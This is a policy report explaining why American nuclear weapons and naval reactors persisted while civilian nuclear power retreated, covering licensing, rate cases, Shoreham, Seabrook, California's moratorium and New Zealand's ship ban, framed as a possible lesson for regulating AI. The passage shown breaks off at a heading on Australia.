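# Why military nuclear programs continued while civilian nuclear power retreated, and what this implies for AI

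## Civilian and military nuclear programs and how each is decided

Nuclear fission was first used as a weapon in 1945 and as a commercial source of electricity about twelve years later. From the 1970s on, in the United States and parts of Western Europe, utilities cancelled reactors, governments closed plants early and some countries banned new ones, partly because of public opposition. Campaigns against nuclear weapons drew bigger crowds and won some concessions, such as an end to American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but every state that had the bomb in 1970 still has it. This contrast is relevant to artificial intelligence because armed forces buy AI models from the companies that sell them to the public, and a backlash could conceivably restrict what consumers get without restricting soldiers and intelligence services.

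In this report, civilian nuclear power means reactors that generate electricity for sale and are usually owned by a utility and licensed by a regulator. A military nuclear program includes a state's nuclear weapons, their production and testing, and the reactors that power its warships. Retreat means cancelled orders, early closures or bans on construction. An industry can retreat in this sense while its output keeps rising for years, as happened in the United States.

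### One technology, two owners

A nuclear power station, a submarine reactor and a bomb all depend on the same chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 or plutonium-239 atom, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and some of those split further nuclei. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A reactor's operators hold *k* at 1 to keep the heat steady. A bomb pushes *k* toward 2 for less than a microsecond, and about eighty doublings are enough to split half a kilogram of uranium. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while warheads and American warship reactors use uranium enriched to around 90 percent or more. But the same enrichment methods can produce both, and any uranium-fueled reactor makes some plutonium.

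The civilian and military institutions were just as closely linked. The wartime Manhattan Project built the first bombs and, at Hanford in Washington State, the reactors that made plutonium for them. In 1946 Congress transferred the whole program to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and gave it a monopoly on fissile material. The AEC made warheads, developed a submarine reactor with the Navy, and then turned to generating electricity. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* describes Shippingport, in Pennsylvania, as the country's first commercial nuclear power plant. The plant grew out of a reactor design for an aircraft carrier, and the Navy's reactor chief, Hyman Rickover, oversaw its construction.

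The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and it gave people whose interests a license might affect the right to request a hearing. The act kept weapons under government control. No private party may own one, and the agency may produce them only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The military's own reactors need no license. The act also kept weapon designs in a special category of secrets. For two decades, the AEC still promoted reactors, licensed them and built bombs. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons work eventually went to the Department of Energy.

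Civilian and military nuclear programs have never been completely separate. The Energy Information Administration's list of commercial units includes several that the federal government owned in whole or in part, among them Hanford N, which made plutonium for warheads and steam for a power station.

### A reactor, from forecast to electricity bill

Buyers placed 42 reactor orders in 1973, the most ever in one year. A utility that decided to build a reactor that year had to forecast demand a decade ahead, because licensing and construction would take about that long. It ordered the reactor and its steam equipment from a manufacturer and raised the money by selling bonds and shares to investors. It then paid interest for years before it could sell any electricity from the plant.

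The utility then applied for a construction permit, sending the regulator a safety analysis and an environmental report for a named site. The regulator's staff reviewed both, and a licensing board held a public hearing, where neighbors or environmental groups with a recognized interest could bring lawyers, call experts and question the utility's witnesses. The losing side could appeal and then go to federal court. State and local bodies made their own decisions about land, cooling water and, in many states, whether the public needed the plant. When construction was nearly done, the utility had to apply for an operating license, and opponents could ask for another hearing. The regulator usually issued this license in two parts, one for low-power testing and one for full power.

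A licensed plant still had to earn back its cost. Most private utilities were monopolies, so a state commission set their prices. Put simply, the commission allowed a yearly revenue of

R = E + D + T + rB

where E is fuel and other operating expense, D depreciation, T taxes, B the value of the plant that the commission accepts as serving customers, and r the permitted return on that value. The fight was usually over B. Consumer groups could argue in a rate case that the company had spent imprudently, or that nobody needed the plant, and whatever the commission struck out of B fell largely on shareholders. Many commissions also kept an unfinished plant out of B, so delay did damage by itself. A company with $2 billion in a half-built reactor, paying 10 percent on it, would add $200 million to its costs for each year lost, before compounding.

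Each of these stages was an access point, where outsiders could delay or block a project. Even a fully licensed plant could still be closed. The Shoreham plant on Long Island received its full license in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted. Later rules shortened the process, but too late for the reactors of the 1970s. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* lists the newer steps as an early site permit followed by a combined license.

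### A missile, from request to warhead

The Long-Range Standoff Weapon, a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the Air Force will launch from bombers, began inside the executive branch. The Air Force wrote a requirement for a new missile, and a council of senior defense and energy officials paired it with the W80-4, a rebuilt version of an existing warhead. Each year the president asks Congress to fund the missile through the Pentagon's budget and the warhead through the Department of Energy's.

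Congress then votes on a bill that authorizes the program and on others that fund it. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.5 billion for the missile, up from about $790 million enacted the year before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. The projected cost of buying the missiles had risen from $9.8 billion to $11.8 billion in two years. The Air Force has to defend that increase before the same committees that have been funding the missile, whereas a utility with a similar overrun would have had to defend it before a rate commission.

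Those committees can refuse, and members sometimes cut programs. But when the Biden administration tried to drop a nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines, Congress wrote it back in through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024.

Once the program is funded, the work moves to secured sites. The Livermore laboratory in California leads the design of the warhead's nuclear parts, the Y-12 plant in Tennessee makes uranium components, a factory in Kansas City supplies most of the non-nuclear components, and the Pantex plant in Texas assembles the warheads. Contractors run these sites for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, and no outside regulator licenses their weapons work. Citizens can write to a senator or vote against one, but they have no license hearing to join or rate case to contest. These arrangements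 provide most of the program's insulation, meaning the legal and political features that keep outside opponents from delaying or blocking it. The insulation was never complete, and environmental law later weakened it at the factories.

The United States keeps some parts of its nuclear weapons program more secret than others. Weapon designs are secret, but the budget is fairly open, and the law requires the Congressional Budget Office to project the cost of nuclear forces every two years. The government published the size of its warhead stockpile from 2010 to 2018, stopped in 2019, and has released figures only intermittently since, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count at the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

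### The figures behind the contrast

The Energy Information Administration's yearly series, added up by decade, gives the American civilian record:

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licenses issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–59 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1960s | 88 | 0 | 21 |
| 1970s | 156 | 59 | 58 |
| 1980s | 0 | 61 | 47 |
| 1990s | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2000–03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 259 | 124 | 132 |

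Buyers cancelled nearly half of the 259 reactors they ordered. Orders fell suddenly, with 108 placed from 1972 to 1974 and only 13 afterward, the last in 1978. Public alarm at the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979, can't have started the collapse, because orders had already stopped. Rising construction costs contributed a good deal, and Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S* lists them first among the causes.

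Nuclear electricity output kept rising after orders collapsed, because plants ordered earlier were still opening. The number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990, and nuclear generation roughly tripled between 1979 and 2003. But these plants were not being replaced. *Nuclear Power in the USA*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, finds no new construction starts from 1977 until 2013. The United States still had 94 operating reactors in 2024, more than any other country, according to federal figures reported in *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World* (Dalton, 2025). Only three had come online since 1996, according to BIC Magazine's *The U.S. operates the world's largest nuclear power plant fleet*, and twelve had closed since 2013.

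Official NNSA figures show that the US warhead stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, stood at 22,217 in late 1989, around the fall of the Berlin Wall, and was down to 3,748 in September 2023. Kristensen and colleagues put it at about 3,700 in 2026, with another 1,342 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Worldwide, they estimate a peak of about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and a total of 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, of which 9,745 are in military stockpiles and the rest are retired. SIPRI also gives 9,745, but its figure is hardly independent, since analysts from the Federation of American Scientists contribute to both estimates.

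Military nuclear programs continued even as arsenals shrank. The world total of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths, mostly in the 1990s, but states kept their weapons laboratories, missiles, submarines and bombers, and still intend to replace them as they age. The decline is nearly over. SIPRI attributes the continuing fall in the total entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired, while the number in military stockpiles is rising again, with China among the states adding to theirs.

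The Congressional Budget Office (2025), in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, estimates that operating and modernizing the country's nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034. People often quote that total as the price of renewing the arsenal, but modernization accounts for $460 billion of it: $309 billion for weapons and the vehicles that deliver them, $79 billion for command and warning systems, and $72 billion for laboratories and factories. Another $129 billion allows for overruns across the whole program. The total leaves out the most recent cost increase for Sentinel, the new land-based missile. Nuclear forces took 3.9 percent of national defense funding in 2014, when most of the big projects were still being planned, and the office expects them to take 9.1 percent in 2031.

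No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in the summer. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting the treaty's limits, but accounts of the American response conflict. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) says Donald Trump rejected the offer, while *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) says Washington never formally answered it. Russia says it will stay within the limits as long as the United States does.

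Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China has just over 600 warheads, while AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so China has little reason to accept limits. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Negotiations had still not begun by early December.

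### Two movements with some of the same people

The movement against nuclear weapons began before the weapons were first used in war. In June 1945, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Protest Movements*, Manhattan Project scientists urged their government not to drop the bomb on Japan. The entry describes three waves of protest after that: one just after the war, one against bomb tests from 1954 to 1963, and one from the late 1970s that produced the nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. There was little public protest between these waves. The sociologist Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that large protests come when experts disagree and the losing side appeals to the public. Most of the time, specialists decide the policy. The movement demanded national or international changes, such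 as a treaty, a vote in Congress or a different president.

Opposition to power plants was more local. According to the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s*, groups formed around particular plants in the late 1970s over concerns about accidents, radiation, waste and electricity bills. They could often identify a specific permit that they wanted a regulator to refuse.

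The International Disarmament Institute describes how environmentalists and peace activists began to see a common cause after Three Mile Island and a 1980 leak at the Indian Point plant north of New York City. Mobilization for Survival, founded in 1977, already wanted to abolish both nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and Helen Caldicott, the pediatrician who led Physicians for Social Responsibility, spoke against both. But many people who feared an accident at a nearby plant were content for the country to keep its missiles.

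## American nuclear power plants: where opponents could delay or stop them

In 1958 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest utility in northern California, announced that it would build a reactor at Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco. Students, ranchers, a veterinarian and a marine biologist organized against it. They objected first to the damage to the coast and later to the danger of an accident. The group grew from about a dozen members to nearly two thousand by 1963 (Piazza and Perretti, 2019, *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*). PG&E gave up the site in 1964, after Atomic Energy Commission staff doubted that the plant could survive an earthquake on the nearby San Andreas Fault.

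Later groups rarely stopped a reactor so directly, but they could usually delay one at an access point. Sometimes the plant became so expensive in the meantime that its owner or a state government abandoned it.

### Hearings and environmental review

A utility's application for a construction permit was public, and it was often the first sign that the utility meant to build. Opponents could then prepare for the hearing. Hearings mattered mainly because they took time, since licensing boards almost never turned a utility down. A board refused an operating license for the first time in January 1984, at the Byron plant in Illinois, and reversed itself that October.

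A lawsuit over a Maryland plant gave opponents more grounds to object. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC had reviewed only radiation, leaving out other effects such as the warm water that plants discharge. Its revised rules required licensing boards to consider these other effects only if somebody raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in July 1971. The judges wrote in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971) that the agency could not "sit back, like an umpire". It had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm and consider alternatives.

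The ruling affected 97 reactors with applications pending, according to *Calvert Cliffs*, an article in Resources later that year. The AEC decided not to appeal. Its chairman, James Schlesinger, told utility executives that he understood their nostalgia for the old ways, but the public now insisted on a say. Construction mostly continued. That November the AEC let work proceed at Calvert Cliffs, partly because stopping would have been very expensive, and the plant began generating in 1975. Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* says the agency halted all licensing for eighteen months, but that can't be quite right, since Pilgrim in Massachusetts and Surry in Virginia both received operating licenses in 1972. The more lasting effect was that each new plant needed a full environmental review, which opponents could challenge at the hearing and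 again in court.

### Rate commissions

In a rate case, opponents could try to reduce either B, the accepted value of the plant in the revenue formula given earlier, or r, the permitted return on it. Anti-nuclear protesters seem to have reduced r even though they were trying to block reactors and had not asked for a rate cut. *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain*, a statistical study of American utilities, found that regulators later allowed lower returns to utilities that protesters had targeted. The effect was larger where politicians and regulators sympathized with the protesters. One explanation the study offers is that protests lead regulators to examine a company more closely and find more problems.

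The most expensive fight over the rate base, the investment on which a utility is allowed to earn a return, took place in New York. The state's Public Service Commission imposed a $1.4 billion penalty on the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) for defective construction and mismanagement at a single reactor, Shoreham, according to Westfair Online. If the permitted return were 10 percent, removing $1.4 billion from the rate base would cost shareholders $140 million a year.

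### Three Mile Island and the evacuation of Long Island

LILCO announced Shoreham in April 1966 at a cost of about $65 million, according to News 12's *Power of the People*. It expected to open the plant by 1973. Newsday blames the company's ambition for much of what followed. LILCO enlarged the reactor, bought land for a second plant and planned two more units at Jamesport, which New York State rejected in 1980. If *Crazy Facts About the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* is right, the estimate for Shoreham had reached $1.5 billion by 1979, more than twenty times the original figure, before anyone argued about evacuation.

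That argument began with Three Mile Island. On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation got out, but for several days officials did not know whether more would follow. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left the wider area. Nobody had prepared properly for such an emergency. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require an emergency plan for roughly the ten miles around a reactor as a condition of a full-power license. It expected state and county governments to help with the plan, because they ran the police, roads and schools.

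Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, refused to take part in emergency planning. Its legislature voted 15 to 1 in 1983 that the county could not evacuate the area safely, and the state government under Governor Mario Cuomo also refused to participate. Both said that Long Island's geography made any plan impossible to carry out, according to *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant*. Many people living east of the reactor would have had to drive toward it to get off the island. In a January 1986 memo, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, the future chief justice John Roberts, then a White House lawyer, wrote that the NRC required a plan that had been tested in an exercise. Local officials typically joined such exercises, he wrote, but Suffolk had declined (Roberts 1986).

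LILCO offered to run an evacuation with its own employees. It became harder to believe the company could do this after a storm in 1985 left parts of eastern Long Island without power for up to two weeks, and customers blamed LILCO. Meanwhile the reactor had run only in tests, at up to 5 percent of full power, and was earning nothing.

In 1987 the NRC changed its rule so that it could approve a utility's own emergency plan and assume that local officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. This took away the county's veto, and Shoreham got its full license in April 1989. But six weeks earlier, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, LILCO had agreed to hand the plant to a state agency for one dollar. In return, New York allowed the company a series of rate increases, so customers paid for much of the reactor. Richard Kessel,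 a consumer advocate who had fought the plant, told the Long Island Press that it would have operated commercially without that deal. He is probably right. The county's refusal had held up the license for six years, but it could not have stopped the plant after 1987. Shoreham closed because the state government opposed it and controlled LILCO's rates when the company was deep in debt.

LILCO spent more than $5 billion in all, about eighty times its first estimate, while prices in general rose roughly fourfold. Westfair Online puts the cost of dismantling the plant at about $186 million, and the Union of Concerned Scientists puts it at nearly $1 billion. The lower figure seems more plausible because the reactor had barely run.

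### Seabrook and Diablo Canyon

Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, faced much larger protests than Shoreham and opened anyway. In 1974 a farmer named Sam Lovejoy sabotaged a weather tower at the site of a proposed plant in Montague, Massachusetts, and turned himself in. The utility postponed that plant the next year and later dropped it. When the NRC issued a construction permit for Seabrook in 1976, Lovejoy and other activists founded the Clamshell Alliance to fight the plant. About 2,000 people joined the group's demonstration in 1977, and police arrested more than 1,400 for trespassing. Waging Nonviolence reports that over 500 refused bail and that the arrests brought the movement national attention overnight.

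Seabrook's owners dropped the second of two planned reactors but finished the first in 1986. They then faced the same obstacle as LILCO. Part of Massachusetts lay within ten miles of the plant, and the state's governor refused to take part in evacuation planning. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in 1988. The plant eventually got its license under the NRC's new rule and began operating in 1990. Massachusetts had no power over the main owner's prices, and the government of New Hampshire, which did, wanted the plant, so nobody was in a position to offer the owners a deal like LILCO's.

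Having learned from Bodega Bay, PG&E dropped its plans for a reactor at Nipomo Dunes, another stretch of scenic coast. In return, the Sierra Club, a leading environmental group, agreed to support one at Diablo Canyon. The deal split the opposition but didn't end it. Over 500 people risked arrest at Diablo Canyon in 1978, and more than 25,000 came to a rally the next year. An engineering error, not the opposition, caused a long delay near the end. In 1981 PG&E discovered that its engineers had used the wrong drawings when they braced parts of the plant against earthquakes, and the NRC suspended the company's license to test the reactor. The two units started supplying electricity in 1985 and 1986.

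Waging Nonviolence argues that both campaigns lost locally but helped win nationally, since regulators approved no new plants for decades after the Seabrook arrests. This is hard to accept in full because reactor orders had collapsed after 1974, three years before those arrests. The protests can't have driven utilities out of the market, though they may have discouraged them from returning.

Diablo Canyon is now California's only nuclear plant, and politicians are still arguing about it. Governor Gavin Newsom said in August 2026 that he would not extend its operation beyond 2030 and left the decision to his successor (Marble, 2026, *Governor Gavin Newsom says he will not extend operation of nuclear power*).

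### California's moratorium and the ruling of 1983

In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15. Unless the federal limits on the industry's liability for accidents were lifted, it would have banned new reactors after a year and held existing ones to 60 percent of their licensed power. After five years, existing plants would have had to cut their output further each year unless two-thirds of the legislature affirmed the safety of the plants and of their waste disposal. Voters rejected it two to one. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric concluded in *California's Proposition 15* that voters found the measure too drastic and worried about higher costs and lost jobs.

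The legislature had passed a milder law that would take effect only if the proposition failed. It left existing plants alone but barred the state's energy commission from certifying new ones until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of high-level waste, mainly spent fuel that stays radioactive for thousands of years. The federal government still has no permanent place to put that fuel, so a ban that may have looked temporary has lasted half a century.

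PG&E and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act overrode, or "pre-empted", California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because Congress had given control of nuclear safety to a federal agency. A district court agreed, but an appeals court did not. In April 1983 the Supreme Court let the moratorium stand, in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*.

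The justices ruled that radiation safety belongs to the federal government, so a state could not legally ban new plants because it thought them unsafe. But Congress had left states their traditional power to decide whether they needed more electricity, what kind of plant should supply it, where it could go and what customers would pay. The case therefore depended on why California had passed its law. The Court accepted the state's argument that its concern was economic: without permanent disposal, spent fuel would fill the storage pools at each plant, and a utility might have to spend unpredictable sums or shut its reactor down.

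The utilities reasonably objected that the economic reasons for the moratorium looked like a cover for fear of radiation, since it grew out of Proposition 15, whose text openly referred to harm to the land and people of California. Justice Byron White, writing for seven members of the Court, answered that Proposition 15 had not passed and was not before the Court. He also declined to look for the legislature's true motive, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons and a state that wanted no reactors could in any case reject each one on economic grounds. He added that Congress could take that power away if states abused it. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but would have let states refuse new plants on safety grounds too.

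The ruling surprised many observers, according to Tarlock (1983), a law professor who approved of the outcome but thought the Court had given too little guidance on pre-emption. In practice, a state that feared reactors could ban them as long as it gave economic reasons. Suffolk County had found another way around the limit, and could object openly on radiation grounds because the NRC's own rule made a license depend on local cooperation. States have no comparable say over whether the country needs another warhead.

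California's moratorium is still in force. In April 2026 a state assembly committee blocked a bill to exempt small reactors, and the sponsor of a second bill turned it into a study to save it, according to *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (Christie, 2026), whose author opposed both bills. Newsom signed the study bill in September. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that lawmakers now worry less about spent fuel than about meeting the state's 2045 clean-energy target.

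### Rancho Seco

Voters closed one working reactor directly. Rancho Seco, near Sacramento, belonged to a public utility whose customers elected its board. The reactor opened in 1975 and broke down often. After a serious malfunction in December 1985, it stayed shut for more than two years while electricity bills rose. In June 1989 about 53 percent of local voters chose to close it, and the utility began shutting it down the next day.

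Sacramento's vote to close its reactor was exceptional. Maine's voters decided three times in the 1980s to keep the Maine Yankee plant open, which ran well and produced cheap power. The warnings about cost and jobs that had defeated Proposition 15 were less persuasive in Sacramento, where customers were already paying for a reactor that often produced nothing.

### How utilities responded

About half of the planned reactors got built despite all this. In their 2015 study, *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, Piazza and Perretti tried to explain why some owners persisted while others quit, using data on 214 reactors that utilities either completed or cancelled between 1970 and 2000. They left out projects that a state government or court had blocked, such as Jamesport, because they wanted to know how companies reacted to public disapproval when the companies themselves made the final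 decision. The study therefore excludes some of the opponents' clearest victories.

To measure disapproval, or stigma, Piazza classified about 5,700 *New York Times* articles on civilian nuclear power as positive, negative or neutral. The measure for a given year was the share of articles from the previous three years that were negative. The two researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how this share affected the odds that a utility would cancel a reactor. Their controls included the reactor's size and type, coal and oil prices, the Three Mile Island accident and the number of recent protests in the same state.

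When negative coverage rose by one standard deviation, the odds of cancellation were about 13 percent higher on average. The effect ranged from 5 to 20 percent and was weakest when the newspaper was covering nuclear power heavily, perhaps because people had grown used to the criticism. Utilities with more reactors among their generating units were less likely to cancel. Piazza and Perretti think these companies had come to see nuclear power as part of their identity.

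The result is suggestive, but the measure of stigma has only one value per year for the whole country, so it could easily reflect other things that changed over the same years. Opposition was only part of the reason utilities canceled reactors. High interest rates (the prime rate passed 20 percent in 1980), slow growth in demand and rising construction costs also led to cancellations, and would have done so without protests.

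Piazza and Perretti tried to rule out cost as an explanation. They found no significant difference in estimated cost between completed and cancelled reactors, but they had estimates for only 84 units, of which utilities had cancelled just 10. This check appears in Piazza's doctoral thesis, *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (2016), which reprints the study. In another chapter, Piazza and Dan Wang found that utilities were more likely to cancel a reactor when the protesters against it made fewer separate demands and used a wider range of tactics.

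In a 2019 study, Piazza and Perretti examined how utilities' decisions to cancel or complete reactors affected later protest. They matched 341 anti-nuclear protests reported between 1960 and 1995 to counties within 100 miles of a planned reactor. Each nearby cancellation was associated with 27 percent more anti-nuclear protest afterward, and each completion with 14 percent less. After a completion, people in those counties protested somewhat more about other subjects, including atomic weapons.

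## Navy reactors: the same technology without the same opposition

American utilities ordered no reactors from 1979 through 2003. In the budgets for those years, Congress funded 56 nuclear-powered warships with a total of 63 reactors. Forty-nine were submarines with one reactor each, and seven were aircraft carriers with two each. These counts are based on the ship list in a handbook from the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the office that runs the ships' reactors.

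Warships are the closest comparison with power stations because both rely mainly on the pressurized-water reactor. Pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The hot water then boils a separate supply, and the steam turns turbines that drive a propeller or a generator. About two-thirds of American power reactors work this way, and most descend from the design the Navy's engineers developed for Shippingport.

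By December 2024 the Navy had built 230 nuclear ships and was running 97 reactors, slightly more than the 94 in the country's power stations. Its nuclear fleet had shrunk after the Cold War. The Navy retired all nine of its nuclear cruisers between 1993 and 1999 and bought three of the 29 Seawolf-class submarines it had planned. Those cuts followed the Soviet collapse and the tighter budgets that came with it, and protest had little to do with them.

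### The Navy as its own regulator

The people who build the Navy's reactors also regulate them. Under a 1982 executive order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), one director heads the reactor offices of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, normally for eight years. The director oversees design, construction and disposal, and writes and enforces the safety rules that protect crews and the public. In 1974 Congress stopped letting one agency both promote and regulate civilian reactors, but it left the Navy's arrangement in place. In December 2025 it reaffirmed that the order stays in force until a law changes it.

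The NRC has no authority over the ships. Its regulations, in the eCFR's *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*, let the Defense Department acquire and use military reactors without a license and exempt contractors who operate reactors aboard government vessels. Reactor projects on land are now using similar exemptions. *Beyond the NRC* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes how the Energy and Defense departments are approving new reactors outside the NRC's process, including one meant for a domestic military base by September 2028.

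Outsiders have occasionally reviewed the program. After complaints about radiation exposure and waste at the Knolls laboratory in New York, the GAO, Congress's auditor, inspected the program's laboratories and training reactors and invited more than 4,000 employees to report problems outside working hours. It found no basis for claims that the sites were unsafe, but noted that the program had "historically been exempt from most oversight" (GAO 1991). The Navy often asked the NRC to review its designs, but it was not required to and could decide which comments to act on.

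### Why so few people objected

Peace activists did protest at submarine bases, mostly against the missiles. Few Americans campaigned against the reactors, and there are several plausible reasons.

Naval reactors are small. Their exact power is secret, but a submarine's reactor probably produces less than a tenth of the heat of a large power station's. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program argues that ordinary local disaster plans are enough for an accident aboard ship, so no county near a naval base has the kind of veto that Suffolk County used against Shoreham. The ships also spend much of their time far from land. But small size and distance from land did not prevent opposition to the *Mutsu*, a Japanese civilian ship with a smaller reactor than a typical submarine's. In 1974 fishermen tried to keep it in port. After its reactor leaked a little radiation on its first test at sea, they kept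 it from returning for about six weeks. American nuclear submarines also met protests when they visited Japanese ports that decade, but the Japanese government let them in.

The Navy's safety record must have helped. The Navy reports more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident or a harmful release of radioactivity. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, put yearly releases of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore at under 0.002 curie, less than the natural radioactivity in the harbor water that one submarine displaces. These are the Navy's own figures, though GAO read over 1,700 incident reports from the Navy's land-based reactors and found no accident that had damaged fuel. Two of the Navy's nuclear submarines have sunk, *Thresher* in 1963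 and *Scorpion* in 1968, killing 228 people, but the Navy doesn't count either as a reactor accident. A good record can't be the whole explanation, because opponents forced PG&E to abandon Bodega Bay before any American commercial plant had had a serious accident.

Secrecy probably protected the Navy from some criticism, because the public could read almost nothing about its submarines, whereas critics of a power station could read the utility's safety analysis and question its witnesses. But the auditors thought withholding so much information had also made the public more suspicious. They found some improperly classified documents but no pattern of using secrecy to hide problems.

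Jobs mattered in the towns that build and repair the ships. The six nuclear shipyards employ about 70,000 people. But power stations bring jobs and tax revenue too. On the Connecticut coast, the Millstone power station is a few miles from the shipyard at Groton, where Electric Boat builds submarines. In 1996, an engineer's complaints about Millstone's handling of spent fuel reached the cover of *Time*. The NRC then kept all three of the station's reactors shut until the owner could show that it was following its licenses, and one never reopened. Nobody had made a comparable case against the submarines, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the engineer could check the company's conduct against a public license and complain to an outside regulator.

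Money and procedure seem to explain more. Taxpayers across the country share the cost of a submarine, and no household sees it on an electricity bill, so the Navy never faced angry customers like those who closed Rancho Seco. It also didn't need a license hearing before starting a reactor. The carrier *Enterprise* first went to sea in 1961. The public got to comment on its reactors, but only on how to dispose of them, in an environmental review that the Navy released in draft in 2022. Environmental law was also less useful against the Navy than against utilities, especially after the Supreme Court ruled for the Navy in a 1981 case about weapons storage in Hawaii.

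Opponents did find one way to intervene, in Idaho, where the Navy sends its used fuel by rail. The state sued under the same environmental law that had delayed power stations since Calvert Cliffs, and in 1993 a federal judge stopped the shipments until the Department of Energy had completed an environmental review. The state soon let a limited number through. The Navy warned that it would fall behind on refueling ships. Under a settlement in 1995, Idaho accepted more fuel and the federal government promised to remove it by 2035. The fleet continued to operate throughout, but Idaho had won terms that no neighbor of a naval base ever got.

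### New Zealand's ban

New Zealand is the main case of a public turning against the ships themselves. It had no nuclear power stations or nuclear shipyards, but years of French bomb tests in the Pacific had made many people hostile to anything nuclear. When American nuclear ships visited in the late 1970s, protesters calling themselves the Peace Squadron tried to block them with yachts, dinghies and kayaks. Others persuaded local councils to declare their districts nuclear-free, and by 1984 more than half the population lived in a nuclear-free district.

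In June 1984 the opposition Labour Party introduced a bill to ban nuclear ships. The bill failed narrowly. Marilyn Waring, a member of the governing National Party, voted for it and then told Prime Minister Robert Muldoon that he could no longer count on her vote on nuclear questions. Muldoon, who had a tiny majority, called an early election, which Labour won that July under David Lange.

The United States tested the new policy by asking to send the USS *Buchanan*, a conventionally powered destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons. Washington neither confirmed nor denied whether any ship had them aboard, so Lange's government couldn't get the assurance it wanted and refused the visit in February 1985. The Reagan administration cancelled joint exercises and cut back the intelligence it shared. In August 1986 it suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 security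 treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. It imposed no trade sanctions. American officials worried less about losing New Zealand's harbors than about Japan, Australia or a European ally following its example.

The dispute and the French secret service's bombing of the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in July 1985 seem to have hardened opinion in New Zealand. Parliament put the ban into law in June 1987. A prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons. The law is stricter about reactors. It bars every ship that runs even partly on nuclear power from the country's internal waters, and the prime minister cannot make exceptions.

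None of this visibly affected the size of the American fleet. Between Lange's election and the end of 1987, the US Navy commissioned 15 nuclear ships and retired 8. It still had many harbors to visit, and the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program now counts more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies. Opposition displaced the program without ending it, because New Zealanders controlled their ports and could change their government but could not vote for the Congress that paid for the ships.

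Later evidence of safety didn't change the law. The United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s. In 1992, a committee appointed by New Zealand's new National Party government concluded that visits by nuclear-powered ships would be safe, but the government kept the ban because it was popular. American warships stayed away until 2016, when the USS *Sampson*, a destroyer without a reactor, visited with the prime minister's approval.

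### Australia: submarines without power stations

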